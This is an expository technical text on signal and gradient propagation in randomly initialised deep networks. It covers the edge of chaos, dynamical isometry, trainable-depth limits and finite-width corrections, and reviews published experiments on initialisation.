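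Changing a weight in layer ℓ perturbs the pre-activations there. In an ordered network the perturbation dies out before it reaches the output, so the loss barely changes and its derivative with respect to that weight is tiny. In a chaotic network the perturbation grows on its way to the output.

The correspondence between gradient growth and the separation of two signals holds only for small perturbations. In a chaotic tanh network, the squared distance between two signals stops growing when it reaches 2q*(1 − c*), while the gradient keeps growing with every layer. A very large gradient in such a network accurately approximates the change in the loss only for very small changes in the weights.

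### When the independence assumption is safe

The weight Wⱼᵢ appears in only one of the N terms of zⱼ, so it has little influence on δⱼ. But the backward sum also has N terms, and the combined effect of N small dependences could remain even as N grows. Yang's *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) proved that this effect vanishes in plain feedforward networks, and that assuming independence gives the correct infinite-width result. The theorems left out batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of a whole batch of inputs, because its gradient has singularities.

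*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) gives an easily checked condition. The output layer's weights must have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network. The condition is on the output weights, although the assumption concerns the hidden weights, because a hidden matrix W can interact with its transpose Wᵀ only along paths through the output layer. These interactions average to zero if the output weights are independent and have mean zero. The result covers recurrent and convolutional networks, batch and layer normalisation, and attention.

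Yang also gives an example in which the condition fails. Multiply a vector of ones by a random N × N matrix W with σ_w² = 1, square each entry of the result z, and output the average of the squares. This output layer has fixed weights of 1/N instead of random ones. Apart from a factor of 1/N, the gradient with respect to z is 2z, and the gradient one step further down is

2Wᵀz = 2WᵀW·(1, …, 1)

Entry i contains the sum Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ², whose terms are positive and add up to about 1, so the entries have mean 2. Their variance is 4, so their mean square is 8. If Wᵀ were an independent copy, each entry would be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the mean square would be only 4. Random output weights vⱼ would turn the sum into Σⱼ vⱼWⱼᵢ², which averages to zero.

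The proofs take the width to infinity at fixed depth, while *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) lets depth and width grow in proportion. The assumption still gives the right average for the growth of the squared error across several layers. But it gives the wrong average for the product of that growth and the growth of the forward signal across the same layers, because both depend on the same weights. This mismatch does not disappear as the network gets larger.

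### The gradients of two inputs

Gradient descent adds up the gradients of many examples. A step that reduces the loss on one image helps with a similar image only if the two gradients point in similar directions. Let δ and δ′ be the errors of two inputs and γ(ℓ) the mean of the products δᵢ(ℓ) δ′ᵢ(ℓ). The steps that led to the recursion for g now give

γ(ℓ) = σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)] γ(ℓ+1) = f′(c(ℓ)) γ(ℓ+1)

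Each layer multiplies the gradient covariance γ by the slope of the similarity map f. Deep in the network, c is close to c*, so this slope is approximately f′(c*) = e^(−1/ξ_c). γ therefore decays exponentially over a depth scale of ξ_c layers in both phases, even where χ₁ > 1 and the gradients themselves explode.

In the ordered phase, c* = 1 and f′(1) = χ₁, so g and γ vanish together and the gradients of different inputs become parallel. In the chaotic phase, the gradients become perpendicular. In the chaotic network with σ_w² = 3.75, f′(c*) is about 0.87, and going back 20 layers multiplies g by about 220 and γ by about 0.07. If the errors for two inputs are equal at the output, their similarity falls to about 0.0003 over those 20 layers, so an update for one input has almost no systematic effect on the other.

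At the edge of chaos, g stays constant, but γ still decreases toward the input as a power of ℓ. For a smooth activation function, 1 − c is about 1/(κℓ), and the slope f′ is about 1 − 2κ(1 − c), or 1 − 2/ℓ. Multiplying these slopes from layer L down to layer ℓ gives γ(ℓ) ≈ (ℓ/L)² γ(L). For ReLU the slope is about 1 − 3/ℓ, so the power is 3. Halfway through a deep network, γ is a quarter of its output value for tanh and an eighth for ReLU.

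The neural tangent kernel, which determines how a very wide network learns under gradient descent, is the sum over layers of γ times the overlap of the activations in the layer below, apart from a term for the biases. On the edge of chaos, the power laws imply that the kernel's value for two different inputs is about a third of its value for a single input if the activation function is smooth, and about a quarter if it is ReLU. In a deep enough network these fractions are the same for every pair, so the kernel carries little information about which inputs are alike.

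Dropout makes the two depth scales differ. For a single input, it only increases the effective weight variance, so g can remain nearly constant through a deep network. The covariance still decays over the depth scale ξ_c, which dropout keeps finite.

### The averaged partial Jacobian norm

The recursion for g uses χ₁, which presupposes a fixed point q*. ReLU at its critical initialisation has no common fixed point, and many architectures have layers for which nobody has worked out the integrals. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, replaced χ₁ with a quantity that one can measure directly in any network. The averaged partial Jacobian norm, or APJN, between layers ℓ₀ and ℓ is

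𝒥(ℓ₀, ℓ) = E[(1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ (∂zⱼ(ℓ)/∂zᵢ(ℓ₀))²]

where N is the width of layer ℓ and the average runs over random initialisations. In the infinite-width limit the squared gradient of the parameters in layer ℓ is the product of three terms: the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the output, 𝒥(ℓ, L), and the squared derivative of z(ℓ) with respect to those parameters. Only the middle one accumulates over the layers above.

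The APJN obeys

𝒥(ℓ₀, ℓ+1) = χ(ℓ) 𝒥(ℓ₀, ℓ), with χ(ℓ) = σ_w² E[φ′(z(ℓ))²]

Here χ(ℓ) depends on the actual variance q(ℓ) of that layer, whether or not the variance has converged. The proof runs from the input upward, so the new weights W(ℓ+1) are independent of everything below them. It then replaces the average of φ′(z(ℓ))² times the squared derivatives of z(ℓ) with the product of their separate averages. Both factors depend on W(ℓ), so this introduces an error, which Doshi and colleagues show is of order 1/N. If ℓ₀ is the input, the error is of order 1/(number of input values) and does not vanish as the hidden layers widen.

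Away from the edge, the APJN grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. Doshi and colleagues call a network critical if its APJN scales as ℓ^(−ζ), where ζ is the critical exponent. For ReLU at σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, every χ(ℓ) is exactly 1, so the APJN stays constant and ζ = 0. For erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh, the critical point is σ_w² = π/4 and σ_b² = 0. There q falls as 1/(2ℓ), and χ(ℓ) is about 1 − 2q, or 1 − 1/ℓ. The product of these factors is proportional to 1/ℓ, so ζ = 1.

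The same argument gives ζ = 1 for tanh at the end point of its edge of chaos, where σ_w² = 1. Gradients therefore vanish with depth there, but a factor of 100 over 100 layers is mild compared with a factor of a trillion. On the rest of the edge, q converges exponentially to a positive q*, and the APJN levels off at a constant.

Doshi and colleagues measured the APJN in networks of width 1,000, with 250 layers for erf and 100 for ReLU, averaging over 100 initialisations. The slopes agreed closely with the predicted exponents. The fluctuations grew toward the output as the ratio of depth to width approached 1/4.

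#### Reading χ off the last layers

The product of all the factors χ(ℓ) includes the early layers, where q still depends on the input. In a network of identical layers, this dependence has died out near the output, so the APJN between two neighbouring layers there gives a good estimate of the limiting value of χ without a fit over depth.

Computing the sum of squared derivatives from its definition would take one backward pass per output neuron. Instead, we can draw a vector of independent Gaussian numbers vⱼ with mean 0 and variance 1, backpropagate the single number Σⱼ vⱼ zⱼ(ℓ+1) to layer ℓ, and add up the squares of the resulting derivatives. The cross terms between different vⱼ average to zero, so the expected value is the full sum. Averaging over a few such vectors gives a somewhat noisy estimate with a few backward passes instead of hundreds.

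With this test, Doshi and colleagues measured χ across values of σ_w and σ_b for networks of 50 layers and width 500. The measured critical lines were close to the infinite-width predictions, including for networks with LayerNorm. The test requires repeating layers. For networks without them, *AutoInit* (He, Doshi and Gromov, 2022) uses the fact that the APJN over many layers is the product of the APJNs of single blocks. Its algorithm multiplies each layer's weights and biases by adjustable scales and tunes these until every block's APJN is close to 1. Because the algorithm takes its measurements on the actual network, it also accounts for finite width.

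### When the average hides the extremes

The APJN is an average over directions. A matrix J scales a set of perpendicular directions by separate factors, its singular values, and at constant width (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² is the mean of their squares. Suppose J has width 1,000, stretches one direction by √1000 and maps the other 999 to zero. Its mean squared singular value is exactly 1, the critical value, but Jᵀ turns every output error into a multiple of the same vector, so the error reaching the early layers can vary along only one direction instead of 1,000.

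A stronger requirement, called dynamical isometry, is that all singular values of J lie close to 1. Backpropagation then approximately preserves the lengths of error vectors and the angles between them. Earlier work had shown that dynamical isometry makes the number of training epochs independent of depth in linear networks. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, asked which nonlinear networks can achieve it.

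Each layer can spread the Jacobian's singular values through its weight matrix W and through the diagonal matrix D, whose entries φ′ differ from neuron to neuron. If W is square with independent Gaussian entries, its squared singular values are spread over the whole range from 0 to 4 times their mean. If W is a random orthogonal matrix scaled by σ_w, its singular values all equal σ_w, because it rotates or reflects its input and then stretches it uniformly.

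At χ₁ = 1 the squared singular values of J have mean 1. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, give their variance V after L layers as

V = L (E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1 + w)

with w = 0 for orthogonal and w = 1 for Gaussian weights. The first two terms in the bracket are the variance of φ′² relative to its squared mean, which is the spread that D contributes. The contributions simply add, layer by layer, because W and D are freely independent. Free independence is the matrix counterpart of statistical independence: roughly, the directions that one matrix stretches lie at random relative to those of the other. If the same directions were stretched in every layer, V would grow exponentially.

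Pennington and colleagues assumed this free independence, although D depends on the weights below it. They checked the predicted distributions against simulated networks of width 1,000. Yang (2020) later proved in *Tensor Programs III* that, in any architecture, random weights become freely independent of such diagonal matrices as the width goes to infinity.

The table applies the formula to critical networks with 200 layers. The tanh values come from numerical evaluation of the two averages.

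| Activation function | σ_w² | V, orthogonal weights | V, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| tanh | 1.05 | 0.9 | about 200 |
| tanh | 2 | about 100 | about 300 |
| ReLU | 2 | 200 | 400 |

With Gaussian weights, V is at least L for any activation function. The largest squared singular value also grows in proportion to depth. For a linear Gaussian network it is about eL, or roughly 540 at 200 layers, even though the average is 1.

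### Why orthogonal weights help tanh and not ReLU

Orthogonal weights remove the spread from W but not the spread from D. For ReLU, half of D's diagonal entries are 0, so each layer erases half of the directions and, with σ_w² = 2, doubles the squared length of the rest. This preserves squared length only on average. Half of the neurons are active at every signal size, so no choice of variances reduces the spread from D. An orthogonal ReLU network has the same V as a linear network with Gaussian weights.

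For tanh, φ′ is close to 1 when the pre-activations are small. Moving along the edge of chaos toward σ_w² = 1 shrinks q*, so D approaches the identity matrix. To leading order, φ′² is 1 − 2z², which has variance 8q*², so orthogonal tanh networks have V ≈ 8q*²L. Keeping V below 1 requires q* to be less than about 0.025 at 200 layers and 0.0035 at 10,000. The drawback is that each layer becomes nearly linear, as also happens when slowing the compression of similarities.

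Pennington and colleagues tested the effect in the 2017 paper with networks of depth 200 and width 400 on CIFAR-10. They compared tanh at σ_w² = 1.05 and at 2 with ReLU at 2, each with orthogonal and with Gaussian weights, under several optimisers. All of these settings have χ₁ = 1, so the mean-field theory of g does not distinguish them. The learning curves still differed. Under every optimiser, networks learned faster the closer their largest singular value was to 1 at initialisation. Networks with dynamical isometry learned orders of magnitude faster than those without it, and well-initialised tanh networks outperformed ReLU networks of the same depth. These were plain networks, in which only the weights and the activation function kept the gradient from vanishing or exploding.

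The equal singular values of isometry help a deep network begin to learn, but training apparently does not preserve them. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Oymak and colleagues that trained feedforward and convolutional networks often have a few large singular values separated from the rest, a pattern they connect with good performance on new data. The 2026 paper also points out that mean-field calculations describe the bulk or the extremes of the spectrum and do not follow individual singular values at finite depth.

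## Tests of the theory on trained plain networks

The calculations so far describe untrained networks with random weights. To connect them to training, Schoenholz and colleagues hypothesized that gradient descent can train a network only if differences between inputs survive the forward pass and the gradients of similar inputs remain similar on the backward pass. Both fade over ξ_c layers, so a trainable network should not be much deeper than ξ_c. The argument does not depend on the data, so the same curve should mark the limit of trainable depth on any data set.

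### The 6ξ_c rule

Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying σ_w² from 1 to 4 and keeping σ_b² at 0.05. Some runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, and others used RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. They chose learning rates by grid search, using 10⁻³ for SGD on networks of up to about 200 layers, 10⁻⁴ for SGD on deeper ones and 10⁻⁵ for RMSProp. They plotted training accuracy against depth and σ_w² after 200 to 14,000 steps and drew multiples of ξ_c over the plots.

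Networks were trainable when their depth was below about 6ξ_c. This limit did not visibly depend on the data set, the optimiser or the length of training, and networks closer to the edge of chaos learned faster. The trainable networks fitted the training data perfectly and reached test accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10.

In the ordered phase, ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁. For χ₁ = 0.9, ξ_c is 9.5 layers, so the depth limit under the rule is about 57 layers. For χ₁ = 0.99, ξ_c is 99.5 layers and the limit is about 600. With σ_b² = 0.05, the limit is about 22 layers for the ordered network with σ_w² = 1.00 and about 44 for the chaotic network with σ_w² = 3.75. A 300-layer network needs ξ_c of at least 50, so σ_w² has to be within about 0.1 of its critical value of 1.76.

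On the edge, ξ_c is infinite, so the rule sets no depth limit, but real networks still have one. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (Bukva, de Gier and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on MNIST with networks of width 784. At σ_w² = 1.76, learning remained efficient up to about 270 layers and then deteriorated. Two effects that ξ_c leaves out may contribute: the slow compression of similarities on the edge, and the random fluctuations of a finite layer, which are not negligible at a depth-to-width ratio of 0.34.

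### Dropout as a sharper test

In the ordered phase, ξ_c is also the number of layers over which the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of e. A depth limit at 6ξ_c could therefore arise in this phase because the network loses the differences between its inputs or because its gradients become too small. The two depth scales differ in the chaotic phase, but they nearly coincide again close to the edge of chaos.

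Dropout makes it possible to test whether gradient size or ξ_c limits training, because it keeps ξ_c finite at every σ_w² but still lets the squared gradient stay constant with depth at one value of σ_w². Very deep networks would train at that value if gradient size alone limited training, but no choice of σ_w² can make them trainable if ξ_c sets the limit.

Schoenholz and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with keep rates of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94, and ξ_c predicted the trainable region accurately at all three. Dropping just 1% of the activations limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, close to the limit of 96 layers that follows from the similarity map, which gives ξ_c ≈ 16 near the edge. Because ξ_c falls roughly as the inverse square root of the dropped fraction, the same estimate gives about 70 layers at 0.98 and 40 at 0.94.

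So a stable gradient size is not enough for training. The experiment does not show whether the network fails because its inputs become indistinguishable or because their gradients become uncorrelated, since both happen over ξ_c layers. For networks that need dropout, *Dropout Universality* uses the same theory to argue for concentrating dropout in the layers near the input.

### Convolutional networks with 10,000 layers

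A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position of an image. Each position holds many numbers, called channels, and the number of channels corresponds to the width N. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, showed that these networks have the same fixed points and the same edge of chaos as fully connected ones. They trained tanh networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST, and the limit of trainable depth was again 6ξ_c.

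A convolutional kernel averages over neighbouring positions and so blurs spatial patterns. Each spatial frequency has its own depth scale, −1/ln(λ f′(c*)), where λ is 1 for a uniform pattern and usually smaller for the others. For a one-dimensional image of eight positions joined in a ring, and a kernel that spreads its variance equally over three positions, the slowest-fading non-uniform pattern has λ ≈ 0.80, so its depth scale is less than five layers even on the edge of chaos.

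To avoid this, Xiao and colleagues put all of the kernel's variance in its central position and set the other weights to zero, which makes λ equal to 1 for every pattern. They also made the central weights a random orthogonal matrix, chose σ_w² and σ_b² on the edge of chaos, and used tanh with a small q* to keep the Jacobian's singular values close to 1. Networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers with this initialisation, called Delta-Orthogonal, all learned in about the same number of epochs (passes through the training data), without residual connections or normalisation. The 10,000-layer network reached a test accuracy of 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. It had only 128 channels, a depth-to-width ratio of 78. Gaussian weights would make such a network untrainable, but orthogonal weights add far less random fluctuation.

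Being on the edge was not enough to train networks this deep quickly. A 4,000-layer network with critical Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 steps, while an orthogonal one with the same weight variance reached 95% after 10,000. Test accuracy also depended on how the variance was distributed across the kernel. With orthogonal kernels that spread it evenly, a 2,048-layer network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly but reached only about 70% on the test images.

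Under this initialisation, each kernel has only a central weight and does not combine neighbouring positions at first, so the network has to learn the operation that makes convolution useful for images. The small q* also makes every layer nearly linear at the start. Test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. The very deep networks first shrank the images to 8 × 8 positions to save computation. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and batch normalisation probably help to define a better class of models, as well as making deep networks trainable.

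### Trainability and test accuracy

The 6ξ_c rule concerns only whether a network can fit its training data, not whether it performs well on new data. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019) analysed the two separately in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, using the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, the kernel's values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix that barely changes during training. The training error splits into independent components, one for each eigenvector of this matrix, and a component with eigenvalue μ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ημt) over t steps at learning rate η. The largest eigenvalue limits η to about 2/μ_max, so the slowest component needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

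The table gives their results for a network of depth L and m training examples.

| Phase | Condition number | Predictions on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | grows as e^(L/ξ_c)/L | continue to depend on the training data |
| Edge of chaos | tends to (m + 2)/2 | fade as 1/L |
| Chaotic | tends to 1 | fade as L e^(−L/ξ_g) |

In the ordered phase, a deep network maps all inputs to nearly the same representation, so the entries of the kernel matrix are nearly equal and training slows exponentially with depth. In the chaotic phase, the diagonal entries grow as χ₁^L while the off-diagonal entries stay finite. Gradient descent can then fit each training example, but learning one has almost no effect on the network's output for other inputs. Predictions on unseen inputs therefore decay with depth over a scale ξ_g = −1/ln(f′(c*)/χ₁). In the chaotic network with σ_w² = 3.75, this scale is about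 2.4 layers, a third of ξ_c.

Xiao and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using every combination of 20 weight variances and 20 depths. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network fitted the training images perfectly but scored about 10% on the test images, chance level for ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but the networks that trained successfully also generalised.

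This seems to contradict the 2016 experiment, in which deep chaotic networks did not train. The learning rate probably explains the difference. In the chaotic phase the largest usable learning rate falls as χ₁^(−L), a factor of about 50,000 for σ_w² = 3.75 and 40 layers. Schoenholz and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for depth but not for σ_w², while the later experiment scaled it to the largest eigenvalue. The 6ξ_c limit is therefore a limit on training itself in the ordered phase, but partly reflects the learning rate in the chaotic phase. Even so, a smaller learning rate in the chaotic phase would only have produced networks that memorise. The kernel analysis is also limited, because the kernel stays constant only in very wide networks with small learning rates.

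### The factor of six

Schoenholz and colleagues estimated the 6 from their plots and did not explain it. At that depth, the difference in similarity between two pairs of inputs has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, but the theory does not predict how much it can shrink before training fails.

The factor of 6 remains an empirical number for tanh networks under ordinary training, and the condition number explains it at best incompletely. If the required number of steps grows as e^(L/ξ_c)/L, then the greatest trainable depth is roughly ξ_c times the logarithm of the number of steps. Training for seventy times as many steps should then add more than four depth scales. But the 2016 experiment covered that range, from 200 steps to 14,000, and showed no obvious dependence on training time.

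### Where on the edge to initialise

Since ξ_c is infinite along the whole edge, the rule doesn't distinguish between points on it or between activation functions, but both affect training. Hayou and colleagues trained networks of 200 layers and width 300 for 100 epochs. In the ordered phase, ReLU, tanh and ELU networks all stayed at chance accuracy. On the edge, tanh outperformed ReLU, with 97.2% against 93.6% on MNIST and 44.1% against 36.6% on CIFAR-10. The gap was larger early in training. After 10 epochs on MNIST, tanh had reached 90% and ReLU 67%. Tanh's advantage is consistent with the faster compression of similarities in ReLU networks.

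Bukva and colleagues looked at how tanh networks differ along the edge. A large q* pushes most neurons into the flat parts of tanh, an effect known as saturation, and a very small one leaves tanh nearly linear. The researchers proposed that the best place is in between, where the outputs of tanh are spread as evenly as possible over the range from −1 to 1. They measured unevenness by the relative entropy between a uniform distribution and the distribution of the outputs,

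½ ln(8πq) + π²/(24q) − 2

which is smallest at q = π²/12 ≈ 0.82. Networks with this q* lie on a straight line in the phase diagram, the line of uniformity, which crosses the edge of chaos at σ_w² = 2.00 and σ_b² = 0.104.

Bukva and colleagues then trained 100-layer networks at points along the edge. On MNIST with typical learning rates of about 10⁻³, accuracy was equally good up to σ_w² of about 2.5, except at the end of the edge where networks are nearly linear, and then dropped sharply. With smaller learning rates, the drop occurred at σ_w² up to ten times larger than the value where the edge crosses the line of uniformity. On CIFAR-10 the drop was gradual. Away from the edge, 300-layer networks performed poorly whether or not they were near the line of uniformity. Bukva and colleagues conclude that being on the edge is necessary but not sufficient for the best training. It is necessary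 only for deep networks, since shallow ones train well off the edge. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, but the line of uniformity only roughly marks where saturation begins to slow learning. A 40-layer network with Swish, which does not saturate for large positive inputs, showed no such drop over the part of its edge that they could compute.

Saturation sets an upper limit on q*, and compression sets a stricter one that depends on the depth L. The compression rate κ from the similarity map grows with q*, so a deeper network needs a smaller q*. Hayou and colleagues proposed choosing the point where κL ≈ 1. For 30-layer tanh networks on MNIST, their rule gave σ_b = 0.071, and a search over many values found the best accuracy at 0.08. At 200 layers, the rule gave 0.022 and the search found 0.02, but 0.02 was the smallest value searched, so the optimum may be lower.

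To measure directly the information lost to compression, Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs through random 40-layer tanh networks and estimated how much information each pair's similarity at the output gave about its similarity at the input. This information stayed constant along the edge while q* was small, and experiments at several depths showed that it began to fall at κL ≈ 2. Caesar therefore recommends the largest q* that keeps κL within this limit, because a larger q* makes the network more nonlinear. The recommended q* is 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96 layers, far below 0.82, the value on the line of uniformity.

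In Caesar's training runs on MNIST, with 96-layer tanh networks of width 64, mean test accuracy after two epochs was 89% at the recommended point and 71% at the end point of the edge (σ_w² = 1, σ_b² = 0). Part of the gain came from rescaling the first layer so that the signal starts at q*. Bukva and colleagues found almost no difference between points with σ_w² well below 2.5, but their networks were twelve times wider and trained for 30 to 100 epochs, which gives networks that learn slowly at first time to catch up. The choice of point on the edge probably matters most when the network is narrow or training is short.

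Training also moves the weights, so their variance need not stay at its initial value. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, followed a tanh network with one hidden layer as it learned to classify small images of clothing. They started it in the ordered phase, at σ_w² = 0.25, and its weight variance rose steadily during training. The test loss was lowest when the variance reached about 1, the value at which repeated application of that layer becomes chaotic. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, could hold the variance there, and the strength that did so gave the best test accuracy. Because the network had only one hidden layer, the experiment does not test the theory's predictions about depth.

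## Corrections for networks of finite width

Each layer's average over its N neurons has a random relative error of about 1/√N, which the maps for q and c ignore. This error matters little in a single layer, but each layer multiplies the signal by a new random factor, and the product of many factors close to 1 can be far from 1.

### A product of random factors

Consider a ReLU network without biases at its critical point, σ_w² = 2. From one layer to the next, the mean square of the activations changes by the factor

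(1/N) Σⱼ 2φ(ζⱼ)²

where the ζⱼ are independent standard Gaussians. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the factor has mean 1 and variance 5/N. At width 100 it typically lies between 0.78 and 1.22.

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the logarithm of the signal's size follows a random walk with one step per layer. The walk drifts downward even though the average factor is exactly 1. For a small error ε, ln(1 + ε) is about ε − ε²/2, so the average step is minus half the variance of ε, or −5/(2N). After L layers the logarithm is approximately Gaussian with mean −5L/(2N) and variance 5L/N. This distribution depends on the width only through the ratio L/N.

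*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves a general version of this law. Let J be the Jacobian of a ReLU network and u a fixed unit vector. For large networks, the logarithm of the squared length of Ju is approximately Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, apart from a constant that depends on the widths of the first and last layers. With Gaussian weights, β is 5 times the sum of 1/width over all layers, so one layer of 10 neurons adds as much to β as ten layers of 100. The proof does not assume gradient independence. Randomly flipping the signs of the weights leaves their distribution unchanged but turns the pattern of active neurons into independent coin flips, so the pattern is independent of the weights at any width.

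At L = N = 100, β is 5. The squared length has a median of about 0.08 and exceeds 1 in only about 13% of networks, but its mean is still 1. Its second moment is about e⁵, or 148.

Hanin and Nica also show that the result depends on the order of the limits. In a linear network with σ_w² = 1, the logarithm tends to 0 if the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, and falls without bound if the depth goes to infinity at fixed width. The Gaussian with mean −β/2 appears only when depth and width grow in proportion.

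### The typical network and the average network

Caesar separates the mean from the typical value with a simple example. Suppose a squared distance starts at 1 and each layer multiplies it by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean over many networks stays at 1, because the average factor is 1. But most networks draw about as many 0.9s as 1.1s, and each pair multiplies the distance by 0.99. After 1,000 layers the median is about 0.007. Roughly 5% of networks end above 1, and their large values keep the mean at 1.

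Multiplying every factor by 1.005 would keep the median at 1, but the mean would grow about 150-fold over the same 1,000 layers, and no setting keeps both at 1. Someone who trains one network will most likely get a typical one, so the median matters more in practice.

To preserve the typical size of a single signal, a linear network of width N needs σ_w² of about 1 + 1/N, and a ReLU network needs about 2e^(5/(2N)), which is 2.08 at width 64. Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, studied leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero. They proved that at any fixed width, the logarithm of the signal's length grows or shrinks at a constant rate per layer, called the Lyapunov exponent, with Gaussian fluctuations around that trend. With two neurons per layer and α = 0.1, He initialisation gives an exponent of −0.82,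 so each layer typically shrinks the signal by more than half. Under He initialisation, the exponent tends to zero as the width grows.

Kogler and colleagues propose choosing the weight variance that makes the exponent zero. Because the walk still spreads as √L, they also suggest drawing roughly √L candidate networks and training the one whose output length is closest to 1. They report better learning, especially in narrow networks. The benefit is limited because rescaling all weights of a ReLU-type network without biases does not change the directions of its signals. In Caesar's tests on MNIST at width 64, the corrected variance raised the accuracy of 32-layer ReLU networks from 91.0% to 92.0%, but 96-layer networks stayed below 50% with or without the correction.

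### Depth-to-width ratio

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida, working with Hanin, expand the distribution of a trained network's outputs in powers of 1/N. They find that the ratio r = L/N sets the relative size of successive terms. When r is close to zero, the infinite-width limit describes the network fairly well. When r is small but not negligible, the first correction is enough. When r is much larger than 1, networks differ so much from one initialisation to the next that the expansion fails, and they call such networks overly deep.

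Finite width adds noise, but it also lets the network learn representations. In the infinite-width limit that the book studies, the hidden layers keep the representations they had at initialisation. The 1/N correction restores the interactions between neurons that allow these representations to change. The optimal ratio of depth to width should therefore be above zero. The book estimates this ratio with information theory and shows that residual connections raise it.

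### A stochastic differential equation for similarity

The infinite-width limit discards the fluctuations, and an expansion in 1/N treats them as small. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) instead lets depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio and treats t = ℓ/N as time. If each layer changes a quantity by a systematic amount of order 1/N and a random amount of order 1/√N, both add up to a finite change over N layers. In the limit, the quantity follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), with drift from the systematic changes and noise from the random ones.

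An ordinary ReLU network has no such limit for the similarity c, because a single layer can change c a lot, for example from 0 to 0.318. On the time scale t, c jumps to 1 immediately. At finite size it approaches 1 even faster than the infinite-width map predicts, as Li and colleagues found in simulations with 150 layers of 150 neurons. They attribute this to the noise shrinking as c approaches 1, which makes a random step that brings two signals close together hard to undo.

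To obtain a limit, they make the activation function more nearly linear as the network grows, a technique called shaping. For a ReLU-like function, they set the slope to 1 + a₊/√N for positive inputs and 1 + a₋/√N for negative ones. The similarity then follows

dc = [ν(c) − ½c(1 − c²)] dt + (1 − c²) dB

ν(c) = ((a₊ − a₋)²/2π) [√(1 − c²) − c arccos c]

where dB is the random increment of Brownian motion. The term ν is the compression caused by the kink, which the infinite-width theory also contains. The other two terms come from finite width alone and do not depend on the activation function, so they are present even in a linear network. For two nearly parallel inputs to a linear network, they make 1 − c typically shrink as e^(−L/N) while its mean grows as e^(L/N).

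In the limit, all inputs become parallel if the slopes' distance from 1 shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, and the network becomes linear if it shrinks faster.

For a smooth activation function with φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) = 1, the shaped version is sφ(z/s) with s = a√N. The variance then follows its own SDE:

dq = (b/a²) q(q − 1) dt + √2 q dB, with b = ¾φ″(0)² + φ‴(0)

If b is positive, q can become infinite at a finite ratio of depth to width. For tanh, b = −2, so this never happens. For softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), b is positive if the function is centred around a point below ln(7/4), or about 0.56. This instability differs from the one at the edge of chaos, where the variance usually stays bounded and the gradients explode.

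Li and colleagues found that simulations of the SDE closely matched the distribution of similarities in finite networks. The theory covers only shaped activation functions, though, and the edge of chaos of an ordinary tanh network requires a separate calculation.

### How far the edge of chaos moves

Caesar's *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* applies the random walk to the squared distance D between two nearby inputs. At infinite width, each layer adds ln χ₁ to ln D. At finite width it adds

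ln σ_w² + ln[(1/N) Σⱼ φ′(zⱼ)² ηⱼ²]

where ηⱼ is the difference between the two signals at neuron j, scaled to variance 1. Three effects change the average step.

- The logarithm of a fluctuating average lies, on average, below the logarithm of its mean. This lowers the step by (3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1)/(2N) and is the largest effect.
- The difference between the inputs becomes slightly aligned with the signal. The larger differences then fall on neurons with large pre-activations, where tanh is flat.
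- The signal's size fluctuates around q*, which changes the average of φ′².

All three are of order 1/N, so the drift per layer is

ln χ₁ + a₁/N

and the variance of the walk grows by b₁/N per layer. For a linear network a₁ is −1, and for ReLU it is −5/2, which agrees with the single-signal results. For tanh on the infinite-width edge, a₁ goes from −1.02 at q* = 0.02 to −2.05 at q* = 1.

With Gaussian weights, the pre-activations of a layer are exactly Gaussian once the layer below is fixed. Caesar therefore simulated the walk exactly by drawing the pre-activations layer by layer, without weight matrices. The measured drift agreed with a₁ to within 2% at widths 64 and 256. The formula fails when the signal's size takes about as many layers to settle as there are neurons in a layer, as happens at width 16 with small q*.

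A typical network preserves the distance when the drift is zero. Since a₁ is negative, this requires ln χ₁ = −a₁/N, which is positive. The finite-width edge of chaos therefore lies at a larger weight variance:

Δσ_w² = −a₁ / (N ∂ln χ₁/∂σ_w²)

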